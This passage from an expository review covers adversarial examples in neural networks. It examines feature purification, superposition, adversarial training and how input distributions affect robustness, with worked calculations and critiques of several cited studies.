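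An attacker now lowers all 10,000 feature values by 0.001, a change of length 0.1. A neuron's own feature contributes 0.001 less, but its mixture contributes 0.005 × 10,000 × 0.001 = 0.05 less. With one neuron per feature and a threshold that silences inactive neurons, the output is about 1.25 before the attack. The 50 active neurons together lower it by 2.55, which flips the answer. Without mixtures, the attacker would do best to change only the 50 active features. A change of length 0.1 would then lower the output by 0.1 × √50 = 0.71, too little to flip an output of 1.

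The attack also lowers the sum of all feature values by 10, so applying the labelling rule to the changed input would also give the new label. Allen-Zhu and Li still count the original label as correct. This is reasonable in their setting, where noise typically changes each feature by more than the attacker does.

The mixture builds up because each gradient step moves a neuron's weights in a direction that correlates with the label. The vector $M\mathbf{w}^\star$, which contains every feature, always correlates with the label to some extent, so each step adds a little of it, even to a neuron that has already learned its own feature. Ordinary inputs barely activate the mixture, so standard training doesn't remove it, even with more data, longer training or weight decay. In an experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li started a network from pure features, and standard training added mixtures to them.

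This weakness differs from the one caused by the frozen starting weights discussed earlier, because here the training data vary in every direction. The direction of the mixture depends on the data and labels, not on the random starting weights. Networks trained separately on the same task should therefore share the weakness, which would explain why adversarial examples often transfer between them.

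The fragile neurons look specialized by most measures. In the example, each neuron's weights have a cosine similarity of 0.89 with its feature. After the threshold removes small values, the neuron's activations on ordinary inputs follow that feature almost exactly. A best-correlation curve computed on ordinary inputs would therefore be close to 1 and would not reveal the neurons' vulnerability to the attack.

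### What adversarial training changes

Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that continuing with adversarial training makes the network robust while changing its weights very little. The ratio of the summed squared changes to the summed squared weights goes to zero as $d$ grows. They call this feature purification, because adversarial training keeps the learned features and removes only the mixtures. If the training attack is a single gradient step, the network becomes robust against all changes to the input of the same length, including those not used in training.

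The proven improvement is small, however. Networks with standard training fail against changes of length $1/k^{0.5+10c}$, while adversarially trained networks withstand changes of up to $1/k^{0.5+c}$, where $c$ is a small constant. The ratio of the two lengths, $k^{9c}$, grows without limit as $k$ increases, but very slowly. The proof also simplifies training by fixing the outgoing weights and raising the thresholds on a preset schedule.

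The evidence for deep networks is experimental. Allen-Zhu and Li compared the weights of two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-34, before and after adversarial training on CIFAR-10. For most neurons, the cosine between the old and new weights was high, roughly 0.8, while different neurons had low cosines with each other. ResNet-34's robust accuracy rose from 0% to more than 42%. But a cosine of 0.8 means that 36% of the new weight vector's squared length is perpendicular to the old one, which is more than a small change. Without a list of the true features, we also can't check whether the lost part was a mixture of them. Allen-Zhu and Li rely on pictures of what individual neurons respond to. For example, one neuron's picture changed from a car mixed with other patterns to a clean car.

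*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses similar data to study neurons that each hold a few features at equal strength. Each neuron outputs its weighted sum only if the sum exceeds a threshold. An active feature switches on the neurons that hold it, which lets an attacker also use the other features in those neurons. With $k$ active features and $m$ features per neuron, the attacker can target up to $mk$ features instead of $k$. If all features matter equally, the damage from an attack of fixed length grows from $\sqrt{k}$ to $\sqrt{mk}$, so it doubles with four features per neuron.

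Many such networks come close to the lowest possible loss on unmodified inputs, but only networks in which nearly every neuron represents a single feature also come close to the lowest loss under attack. This result describes the best possible networks and does not show that training finds them.

Xing and colleagues extend the argument to contrastive learning, in which a network learns without class labels to tell whether two inputs are versions of the same image. The network scores each pair by multiplying the two inputs' values for each feature and adding up the products. An attacker might make an inactive feature slightly active in one input. If the other input is a version of the same image, its value for that feature is zero, so the product is still zero. If the other input shows a different image, the feature may be active there, which changes the score. The benefit of having one feature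 per neuron therefore comes almost entirely from pairs of different images.

They also tested whether a network stays robust when it is reused. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, then replaced its last layer and trained only the new layer. The table gives accuracy on unmodified images and robust accuracy under PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation size of 8/255.

| Training of the network | Training of the new last layer | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
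|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 95.5% | 0.1% |
| Standard | Adversarial | 47.7% | 10.9% |
| Adversarial, with labels | Standard | 84.7% | 42.9% |
| Adversarial, contrastive | Standard | 83.1% | 39.3% |
| Adversarial, with labels | Original layer kept | 81.0% | 49.5% |

Most of the robustness therefore depends on the earlier layers, as expected if purification occurs, but any other useful change to those layers would produce the same pattern. The direct evidence of purification in these networks is that their first-layer weights, viewed as images, contain fewer colours after adversarial training.

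In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) reach a different conclusion about what adversarial training does. In their data, an image consists of patches, and each class has its own robust feature $\mathbf{u}$, which is strong but appears in few patches (like a cat's ears), and its own non-robust feature $\mathbf{v}$, which is weak but appears in many (like a faint texture). A neuron's weights are roughly $A\mathbf{u} + B\mathbf{v}$.

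In the simulation, one patch contains the robust feature at strength 2, and 15 patches contain the non-robust feature at strength 1. With the smoothed ReLU, a feature's early growth depends on the sum of its cubed strengths. This sum is 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one, so standard training mostly learns the non-robust feature. The attacker can change a patch by 1.2, which is enough to erase the non-robust feature but not the robust one.

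Adversarial training starts the same way. Once the network relies on the non-robust feature, the attacks erase that feature and it stops growing, while the robust feature continues to grow. In the simulation, this switch happened after about 150 epochs. Until then, the network classified unmodified inputs perfectly but had a robust accuracy of zero.

This kind of robustness has little to do with specialization, because a neuron that responds only to $\mathbf{v}$ is as specialized as one that responds only to $\mathbf{u}$. It also conflicts with feature purification as a general principle, because under feature purification adversarial training neither learns new robust features nor drops non-robust ones. The two theories make different assumptions about the data, and real images may partly fit both. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Li and Li found that standard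 training mostly learned non-robust features and that adversarial training shifted learning towards robust ones. Like Ilyas and colleagues, they measured this with rebuilt images, so the results describe whole networks, not single neurons.

### How small interferences add up

In all these theories, each feature has its own direction, perpendicular to the others. A layer of $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than $n$ features, they can't all be perpendicular. This is called superposition. As Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, the common image classifier ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 classes from a layer of only 512 neurons.

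Suppose a layer represents $p$ features by directions $\mathbf{f}_1, \dots, \mathbf{f}_p$ of length 1, and feature $i$ has the value $a_i$. The layer's activations are $\mathbf{h} = \sum_i a_i \mathbf{f}_i$. To recover feature $j$, a later layer can take the product with its direction:

$$\mathbf{f}_j \cdot \mathbf{h} = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\, (\mathbf{f}_i \cdot \mathbf{f}_j).$$

When features share neurons, the value read for one feature includes a sum of interference from the others. On ordinary inputs most features are zero, so the sum has few terms, and a negative bias followed by a ReLU can remove small errors. An attacker can change all the features at once and choose the sign of each change so that the errors add up.

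If the attacker can change the feature values by a total length of $\varepsilon$, the largest possible shift in the reading of feature $j$ is

$$\varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_{i} (\mathbf{f}_i \cdot \mathbf{f}_j)^2}.$$

The square root is 1 without superposition, but with superposition the sum under the root averages at least $p/n$ over all features $j$. If the columns of a matrix $W$ are the feature directions, the $n$ eigenvalues of $WW^\top$ add up to $p$, so their squares add up to at least $p^2/n$. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all squared dot products between feature directions, and dividing it by the $p$ features gives an average of at least $p/n$.

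For 100 features in 20 neurons, the average is at least 5, so the attacker's leverage over a typical feature is about √5 = 2.24 times what it would be without superposition. At this minimum, if feature $j$'s overlaps with the other 99 features are equally large, each is about 0.2. If the attacker changes all 99 by 0.02, each shifts the reading of feature $j$ by only 0.004, for a total of 0.4. This combined change has a length of 0.2, and a change of the same length to feature $j$ alone would shift its reading by only 0.2.

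Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit the difference is much larger. Changing every feature by 0.02 shifts the reading by about 0.42, compared with 0.02 if feature $j$ had a direction to itself. Errors in one layer can also cause errors in the next.

### Superposition in a toy model

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this mechanism in a toy model that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model compresses 100 features into 20 neurons and then tries to reconstruct them:

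$$\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \max(0,\ W^\top \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}).$$

The loss is the squared difference between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}'$. If every feature is always active, the model represents only some of them, because interference would increase the loss too much. If features are often zero, interference is rarer and the model represents more of them. The experimenter can therefore control superposition by varying sparsity, the probability that a feature is zero.

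Gorton and Lewis measure superposition as the number of features per neuron. They divide the sum of all squared weights in $W$ by the number of neurons, since each represented feature has a column of length about 1 and so adds about 1 to the sum. Their printed formula divides by the number of features instead, which must be a slip, because they treat values above 1 as the sign of superposition and the printed formula could hardly exceed 1.

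Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models, varying how often each feature was active from always to 10% of the time. The attacker could change an input by 10% of the average input length to make the reconstruction worse. Vulnerability rose with superposition. For a second type of attack, designed to distort one output feature at a time, the correlation between vulnerability and superposition was about 0.99. Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make sparse models look more robust.

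Even when features share every direction, vulnerability depends on how the model arranges them. Under the main attack, it fell sharply where the models arranged features in antipodal pairs, which are two features that point in opposite directions. The ReLU plausibly explains this. Ignoring biases, the readings of such a pair are $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. If only feature 1 is active, the reading of feature 2 is zero and stays zero under small changes. Each feature also interferes with only one other.

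Gorton and Lewis then tested the reverse effect and found that adversarial training on an equal mix of unmodified and attacked inputs lowered superposition at a given sparsity. In the pair of models they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the model with standard training as in the adversarially trained one. However, the adversarially trained models were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. They conclude that some arrangements of features are more robust than others with the same number of features per neuron.

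### Which features adversarial training drops

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) examined which features the toy model drops during adversarial training. He multiplied the values of 30 of the 100 features by 6.0 to make them strong, and those of the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. At all four sparsity levels he tested, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At the two highest levels, the model with standard training dropped none.

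The design makes this outcome likely. The attacker's limit is 10% of the average input length, which mostly comes from the strong features. At the highest sparsity, the limit is about 0.9, more than four times the largest value a weak feature can have, so the attacker can erase or fake any weak feature. Ignoring a weak feature also adds little error, because errors scale with the square of the values and a strong feature therefore counts (6.0/0.2)² = 900 times as much as a weak one.

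The result still suggests how adversarial training reduces superposition. By the calculation above, reducing the number of features in 20 neurons from 100 to 30 lowers the attacker's typical leverage over a remaining feature from 2.24 to √1.5 ≈ 1.22. A model under attack therefore benefits from dropping its least important features. Elimadi also found that adversarial training dropped more features in an experiment where they all had equal strength, but he had restricted that experiment to sparsity levels where this happened consistently.

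Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more than the ones the model kept, but the printed formula does not support this comparison. It computes interference from $WW^\top$, which is a 20 × 20 matrix comparing neurons, since $W$ has 20 rows and 100 columns. Comparing features requires $W^\top W$, which is 100 × 100. The formula may be only a misprint, but Elimadi also normalizes $W$ first, and a dropped feature has a column of almost zero length. If he did this by scaling each column to length 1, the directions of the dropped features would be mostly leftover noise. This would not affect the count of 70 dropped features, which depends only on the lengths of the columns.

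### Enough to cause attacks, but not the only cause

Stevinson and colleagues, who first released their study in October 2025, studied classification instead of reconstruction. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each of $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the input into $m$ neurons and computes the class scores from those. Because the rule for the correct class is known, they could recompute that class after every attack, as Yang and colleagues did with their teacher.

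For this network, the most efficient way to raise the score of class $b$ over that of class $a$ is a change

$$\boldsymbol\delta \propto W_e^\top (\mathbf{w}_b - \mathbf{w}_a),$$

where $W_e$ compresses the input and $\mathbf{w}_a$ and $\mathbf{w}_b$ are the weights for the two scores. The attack therefore changes the evidence for a third class in proportion to how much that class's direction overlaps with the difference between the other two. PGD found nearly the same attacks without using the formula. The cosine between PGD's changes and the predicted ones was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 neurons and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 neurons.

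When the network had as many neurons as classes, it could give each class a direction perpendicular to the others, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at any size tested. Any attack that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer. With a fixed number of neurons, robust accuracy fell as the number of classes rose. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

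Interference also affected whether attacks transferred. When the features were independent, each network arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred.

These experiments show that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that it is necessary. The student that matched its teacher perfectly on a plane had only two features for its two neurons and was still easy to fool, which suggests that superposition is not necessary.

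Their results on photographs are consistent with this. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with a narrow layer before the class scores. They checked whether the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack affected classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with 2 neurons in the narrow layer but only 0.16 with 10. Attacks on the 10-neuron version still succeeded, although the classes hardly interfered in that layer. These attacks may have exploited interference in earlier layers, which this test doesn't cover, or a different weakness.

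A network without a narrow layer can also use few directions. As Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, the number of directions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the last hidden layer fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay can therefore increase interference between classes while shrinking the frozen starting weights that cause a different weakness.

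### Measuring superposition in image networks

Testing the account in earlier layers requires an estimate of how many features those layers represent. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations with a few candidate features at a time. They trained the autoencoders on ResNet18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet against $\ell_2$ attacks of different sizes. With the same number of features active, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since autoencoders reconstruct activations less accurately when many features overlap.

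The autoencoder's loss is only a proxy for superposition, and they write that they know of no other change that would lower it. But the loss could also be lower because robust networks represent less detail. Suppose two networks give every feature its own neuron, but a typical image activates 8 features in one and 80 in the other. An autoencoder that may use only 8 candidates at a time will reconstruct the first network's activations much better, although neither network has any superposition. Elimadi's toy model also dropped features under adversarial training, so this is a realistic concern.

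Gorton and Lewis also counted how many candidate features each image activated. In the last stage of the network, the average was 126 for unmodified images and 351 for images attacked with PGD. An attack that exploits interference should activate many unrelated features, which is consistent with the increase under PGD, but the average for FGSM was only 128. The autoencoders may also describe attacked images poorly, because such images can produce activations unlike those they were trained on.

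Evidence against a simple link comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, who found that adversarial training can increase superposition. They also use a sparse autoencoder, but they measure how evenly a layer's activity is spread over the candidate features. If candidate feature $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the total activity, the effective number of features is

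$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Four features with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one of them has 70% of the activity and the others have 10% each, $F$ is 2.6. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In toy models with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true values.

Bereska and colleagues then applied adversarial training to several types of network on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. On two-class tasks, the effective number of features rose, at most doubling. On ten-class tasks, it tended to fall, by up to 60%. Small networks lost features, while large ones gained them. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in deep layers grew up to fourfold. The deep layers no longer gained features when the network was a quarter of its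 original width.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity adds defensive features, while one without it drops some features. This could reconcile their ResNet-18 result with that of Gorton and Lewis, because classifying 1,000 ImageNet classes requires more capacity than classifying ten CIFAR-10 classes. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and the two studies also use different measures. Bereska and colleagues' measure can rise simply because a network uses the same features more evenly. Even so, their results show that a network can become more robust while its measured superposition rises, so the level of superposition alone does not reliably indicate robustness.

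### Rotating the hidden layer

Superposition and specialization are different properties. In the toy model of 100 features, the output depends on the weights only through $W^\top W$ and the biases. If we rotate the hidden layer by replacing $W$ with $QW$, where $Q$ is a rotation, then

$$(QW)^\top (QW) = W^\top Q^\top Q W = W^\top W.$$

The model still computes the same function and has exactly the same adversarial examples. The angles between its feature directions stay the same, so the amount of superposition does too. But each neuron now responds to a different combination of features.

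The smallest example has two independent features with equal variance and two neurons, $h_1 = x_1$ and $h_2 = x_2$. Each neuron follows one feature perfectly, so both best correlations are 1. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the neurons compute

$$h_1 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Both neurons' best correlations fall to 0.707, low enough to count them as unspecialized. The two features are still not in superposition, because their directions are perpendicular. Stevinson and colleagues similarly prove that rotating the feature directions in their classifiers leaves the most efficient attacks unchanged. Their networks with as many neurons as classes had no adversarial examples, even though nothing in a linear hidden layer would make the class directions line up with single neurons.

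The example works because the hidden layer has no ReLU. With a ReLU, the input (1, 0) would give activations of (0.707, 0) after the rotation instead of (0.707, −0.707), and the network would lose information. In most image classifiers, the neurons' directions therefore matter, because rotating a layer can change the function. But the example still shows that low specialization isn't enough on its own to make a network fragile.

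Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, always reduces specialization because some neurons must respond to several features. A rotation or dense mixtures can also reduce specialization. Allen-Zhu and Li assume more neurons than features, so the mixtures in their theory can't come from a shortage of neurons.

Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, may reduce superposition while also making neurons less specialized. Bereska and colleagues found that it lowered the effective number of features by up to half. They suggest that each feature has to spread over several neurons so that it isn't lost when some are switched off, which leaves room for fewer features.

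Some training methods directly favour single-feature neurons. *Beyond Interpretability* compares ordinary contrastive learning with a version in which activations can't be negative. The ordinary loss depends only on products between activation vectors, so rotating all the vectors together doesn't change it, but the constraint rules out most rotations. A classifier trained on the constrained features was more accurate on images with random noise, and its advantage grew with the amount of noise. Applying a sparse autoencoder to the ordinary features had a similar effect. However, these experiments used random noise, and a network that resists noise can still be vulnerable to an attacker, as the networks with low class selectivity showed.

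In 2022, Cianfarani, Zhao and colleagues reported in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* that adversarially trained networks lack specialization between layers. This appears to contradict the idea that robust networks are more specialized, but it concerns layers rather than individual neurons. In networks with standard training, layers far apart represent images differently. After adversarial training, distant layers were much more similar, on CIFAR-10 and on two subsets of ImageNet. The similarity grew with the size of the training attack, and making the network ten times as wide did little to reduce it.

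Their measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two layers through

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\, \|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where each row of $X$ and $Y$ contains one layer's activations on one image, after subtracting each neuron's mean, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A network in which every layer passed on the same 50 single-feature neurons would have perfectly specialized neurons and no specialization between layers. CKA also ignores rotations, so the two hidden layers in the 45-degree example have a CKA of exactly 1, although only one of them has specialized neurons.

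## Equal specialization, unequal robustness

Rotating a hidden layer can make its neurons less specialized without changing the network's robustness. Networks with similar specialization can also differ in robustness, as in a case Yang and colleagues report in the appendix to their study. One student learned partly from images rebuilt to contain robust features, and another had 300 epochs of standard training. Their sorted best-correlation curves were nearly the same, but under attack the first student agreed with the teacher on 45.39% of images and the second on 61.73%.

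### A student trained on robust features

The rebuilt images follow the recipe of Ilyas and colleagues described earlier. If $g(\mathbf{x})$ stands for the activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network, the rebuilt version of a training image $\mathbf{x}$ is

$$\mathbf{x}_r = \arg\min_{\mathbf{x}_r} \|g(\mathbf{x}_r) - g(\mathbf{x})\|_2.$$

The search takes 1,000 gradient steps. If it starts from a picture of a truck and is meant to match the activations of a cat picture, patterns that the robust network ignores should stay roughly as they were in the truck picture. Over the whole data set, these leftover patterns are unrelated to the labels.

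In the teacher-student setting the teacher supplies the labels, and it might still classify the new picture as a truck. Yang and colleagues therefore added a term that also brings the teacher's logits $L_t$ close to those for the original image:

$$\mathbf{x}_r = \arg\min_{\mathbf{x}_r} \; 0.5\,\|L_t(\mathbf{x}_r) - L_t(\mathbf{x})\|_2 + \|g(\mathbf{x}_r) - g(\mathbf{x})\|_2.$$

They took $g$ from a student with 150 epochs of adversarial training. Then they gave a different student 150 epochs of standard training, followed by 150 epochs on the rebuilt images. All students learned from the teacher's logits.

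| Student | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard training, 150 epochs | 35.88% |
| Standard training, 150 epochs, then robust features, 150 epochs | 45.39% |
| Standard training, 300 epochs | 61.73% |
| Adversarial training, 150 epochs | 83.27% |

Training on robust features raised the curve and increased robust accuracy by 9.51 points. Another 150 epochs on ordinary images raised the curve about as much but increased robust accuracy by 25.85 points, which is 16.34 points more.

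The third finding listed in the appendix attributes the better result to the student with 150 epochs of standard training. This must be a mistake for 300 epochs, because the table shows that the 300-epoch student did better, and the explanation after the list names that student. The appendix also calls the other student "slightly" less robust, which is hard to reconcile with a 16-point gap.

Yang and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither. One is that when two students are about equally specialized, other factors such as the data distribution may affect their robustness. The other is that the rebuilt images mainly correct out-of-plane errors, while in-plane errors may do more damage.

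Their own measurements cast doubt on the second explanation. In the first layer, the robust-feature student had about the same in-plane deviation as the student with 300 epochs of standard training, and a slightly smaller out-of-plane deviation. The two students should therefore have been about equally robust if in-plane errors matter most, and the robust-feature student should have been more robust if out-of-plane errors matter as well.

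The two students could also differ in specialization despite their similar curves. They may have matched different teacher neurons, or their unmatched neurons may differ. Li, Pan and colleagues similarly showed that a network can be fragile even when every neuron has the right best match (Proposition 4.8). Chance may also have contributed, because there was only one student of each kind.

### Do the rebuilt images make a network robust?

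Later work suggests that robust-feature data sets protect a network less than the original results implied. Ilyas and colleagues had already found that a network trained on the rebuilt images had a robust accuracy of 21.85% against $\ell_2$ attacks of size 0.5, compared with 70.90% after adversarial training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with $\ell_\infty$ attacks. At size 3/255, robust accuracy was 42.2% for the network trained on rebuilt images and 83.2% for the adversarially trained one. At size 8/255, the figures were 2.0% and 61.6%.

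To find out why, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks in the same way from different random starting weights. If an adversarial example built against one network also changes the outputs of the other four, it probably manipulates a real feature of the data, because separately trained networks tend to learn the same predictive features. If the other outputs hardly change, the example exploits a quirk of one network. They scaled the change so that 1 is the typical difference between two ordinary images of the classes involved. At 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks on the network trained on rebuilt images scored below 0.1. Most of the successful attacks therefore manipulated real, non-robust features, which the rebuilding was supposed to make useless.

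Crawford and colleagues used this network to rebuild the training images again. The results looked much more like images rebuilt with a standard network than like those rebuilt with an adversarially trained one. Their explanation is that a robust feature can consist of many useful but non-robust ones. Images that contain the robust feature therefore also contain its non-robust parts, which standard training can learn.

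This could explain only part of the shortfall of Yang and colleagues' student. Copying the teacher's non-robust features does not reduce a student's agreement with the teacher. Agreement falls only if the student learns non-robust features that the teacher lacks, or combines such features differently. Crawford and colleagues did not use a teacher or measure individual neurons.

The scores may also be too high. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) found in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* that networks trained on Ilyas and colleagues' robust data set have vanishing gradients with respect to the input, a form of gradient masking. Attacks that don't rely on gradients succeed against these networks once the permitted change to the input is large enough. Ilyas and colleagues had checked their result with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with the CW loss, and robust accuracy levelled off at 48.27%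 for changes with an $\ell_2$ size of 0.25. But both attacks use gradients, so this check could not have revealed the problem.

If the same thing happened to Yang and colleagues' robust-feature student, its true robust accuracy is below 45.39%, and the gap to the equally specialized student could be wider. An attack that uses only the students' outputs would show whether it did.

### How the data can decide

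The other explanation, the data distribution, is easier to examine with a single input value. A teacher with the neuron $\max(0, x)$ classifies a number as positive if it is above 0. A student has the neuron $\max(0, x - 0.05)$, so its threshold is 0.05. The attacker may shift the input by up to 0.3 and succeeds if the two networks then disagree, as in an oracle-adversarial example.

The networks disagree only on inputs between 0 and 0.05. The attacker can move any input between −0.3 and 0.35 into this interval. If the inputs are evenly spread from −1 to 1, 0.65/2 = 32.5% of them are in that range, so agreement under attack is 67.5%. If the inputs instead have absolute values between 0.5 and 1, the closest is 0.45 away from the interval. The attacker can move an input by only 0.3, so the attack always fails and agreement is 100%.

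The two neurons have a correlation of 0.999 on the evenly spread inputs and 0.9998 on the separated ones. The weights are identical in both cases, and the curve would be practically the same. The entire 32.5-point difference in robustness comes from the number of inputs near the threshold.

Under the ordinary definition, in which the original label stays correct, the robust accuracy of even a perfect copy of the teacher depends on the data in this way. The copy's threshold is exactly 0, so when the inputs are evenly spread, an attacker can flip its answer on every input between −0.3 and 0.3. Its robust accuracy is 70% on these inputs, compared with 100% on the separated inputs.

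So far only the test inputs have changed, but training inputs can matter too. A student trained only on the class labels of the separated inputs gets a perfect score with any threshold between −0.5 and 0.5. The table includes a student that learned a threshold of 0.3.

| Student's threshold | Inputs | Correlation | Agreement without attack | Agreement under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Evenly spread | 0.999 | 97.5% | 67.5% |
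| 0.05 | Separated | 0.9998 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | Evenly spread | 0.955 | 85% | 55% |
| 0.3 | Separated | 0.987 | 100% | 90% |

All four correlations are above 0.9, the level at which Yang and colleagues call a neuron specialized. A correlation averages over all inputs, so a large error in a narrow range hardly affects it. But an attacker can move many inputs into that range.

Data can therefore affect robustness in two ways. First, more varied training inputs increase specialization by forcing the student's neurons to match the teacher's more closely, which leaves an attacker less to exploit. Theorem 2 suggests this effect, and the experiment with random noise partly supports it. Second, data can affect robustness without changing specialization, because the position of the inputs determines how much damage a given mismatch can do.

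We can isolate the second route by keeping a network fixed and changing only the test inputs. Ilyas and colleagues did this with a network trained on their robust data set. Against $\ell_2$ attacks of size 0.25, it scored 77.33% on the rebuilt training images, 62.49% on rebuilt test images and 48.27% on ordinary test images. Having already seen the training images raises the network's first score. It had seen neither set of test images, so its robust accuracy differed by 14.22 points between them with every neuron's weights unchanged.

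This route can't explain the difference between Yang and colleagues' two students if both were attacked on the same test images, as they appear to have been. The training images would then have to explain it, by causing errors in places where an attacker can exploit them but they barely affect the curve. To check this, one could train several students on ordinary images and several on rebuilt ones, select pairs with equal curves, and map where each student disagrees with the teacher.

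### The same pictures with different pixel values

Experiments on images confirm that the input distribution can greatly change robustness while the task stays the same. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) transformed image datasets without changing what the pictures show, then trained and tested new networks on each version.

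They begin with a case in which the best classifier is known. Inputs have $d$ values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label depends only on whether the first value is above 1/2. A perfect classifier makes no mistakes, and an attacker who may change each value by $\varepsilon$ can flip its answer on a share $2\varepsilon$ of inputs. Ding and colleagues then rearrange the inputs one-to-one so that the label depends on whether the sum of all values is above $d/2$. A perfect classifier still exists, but the attacker can now push all the values in the same direction, and the share of vulnerable inputs is at least

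$$1 - \frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 3,072 values and a change of 8/255, the share is 6.3% in the original arrangement and at least 91.7% in the new one. A single neuron can compute either rule, and a student with a neuron that copied the rule exactly would have a best correlation of 1 in both cases.

For photographs, Ding and colleagues increased the saturation of CIFAR-10, pushing each pixel value $x$ towards 0 or 1:

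$$\hat{x} = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

At level $p = 2$ the image is unchanged. At $p = 16$, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.91 and a value of 0.4 becomes 0.09. The pictures look garish, but networks with standard training classified them almost as accurately as the originals. For adversarially trained networks, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while accuracy on unattacked images fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. At $p = 1$, which moves values towards the middle, robust accuracy was only 33.0%.

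The four-input classifier from the beginning shows one way this can happen. With weights (1, −1, 1, −1), the input (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5) has a score of 0.2, and an attacker can cancel it by changing each value by 0.05. After saturation at level 16, the score is 0.82 and the attacker has to change each value by about 0.20, four times as much, even though the weights are the same.

Less extreme transformations also affect robustness. Making the CIFAR-10 images brighter or darker barely changed ordinary accuracy but changed robust accuracy considerably. A harder classification task can also be easier to make robust. When Ding and colleagues reduced pictures of clothing to outlines, accuracy after standard training fell from 92.7% to 88.3%, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks rose from 65.3% to 86.6%.

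Ding and colleagues tested two simple explanations for the effect of saturation on robustness. The first was that an attacker has less room to change a saturated image, because pixel values can't go below 0 or above 1. When they let the attack leave this range, the expected difference did not appear. The second was that saturation moves images of different classes further apart. This distance tends to go with robustness, but it doesn't explain the effect on its own. When they rescaled versions of the handwritten digits in MNIST to have the same average distance between classes, 7.01, resilience to attack was still 90.3% for blurred digits, 95.5% for the originals and 98.6% for digits in pure black and white.

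The experiments used a new network for each version and did not compare individual neurons, so we can't tell from the results which of the two routes was at work. Saturated images may also have produced more specialized neurons. Training a teacher and several students on each version would let researchers compare students with equal curves. Until someone does this, the results mainly show that a curve from one data set can't be used to predict robust accuracy on another, even if the images have the same content.

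### Resolution and the amount of data

Resolution has a similar effect. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, 2026) reduced high-resolution images to several smaller sizes and attacked networks trained at each size. For every type of network, higher-resolution images were easier to attack, even though they showed the same things.

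Several theorems appear to predict this. In one by Shafahi and colleagues, the inputs of a class lie in a cube with sides of length 1, and their density is nowhere above $U$. If a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to the class, it misclassifies an input of that class, or an $\ell_2$ change of size $\varepsilon$ can fool it, with probability at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

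For evenly spread inputs, $U$ is 1, and a change of size 1 works on at least 99.3% of them. But if the inputs are concentrated enough that $U$ is 1,000, the bound is negative and gives no information. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes are concentrated in a share of the available volume that shrinks exponentially as resolution increases. The theorem therefore can't explain their results, and the researchers leave open whether geometry, the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

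A simple argument suggests that the extra pixels don't make robustness impossible. Suppose each pixel of a small image is the average of a block of pixels in the large one. A network for large images could first average each block and then apply the network for small images. To fool it, an attacker would have to change the pixels by as much, on average, as to fool the small-image network. If trained networks become easier to fool per pixel, they must be using the extra detail in a fragile way. Their neurons could be less specialized, or they could specialize in non-robust features, but the study does not measure which.

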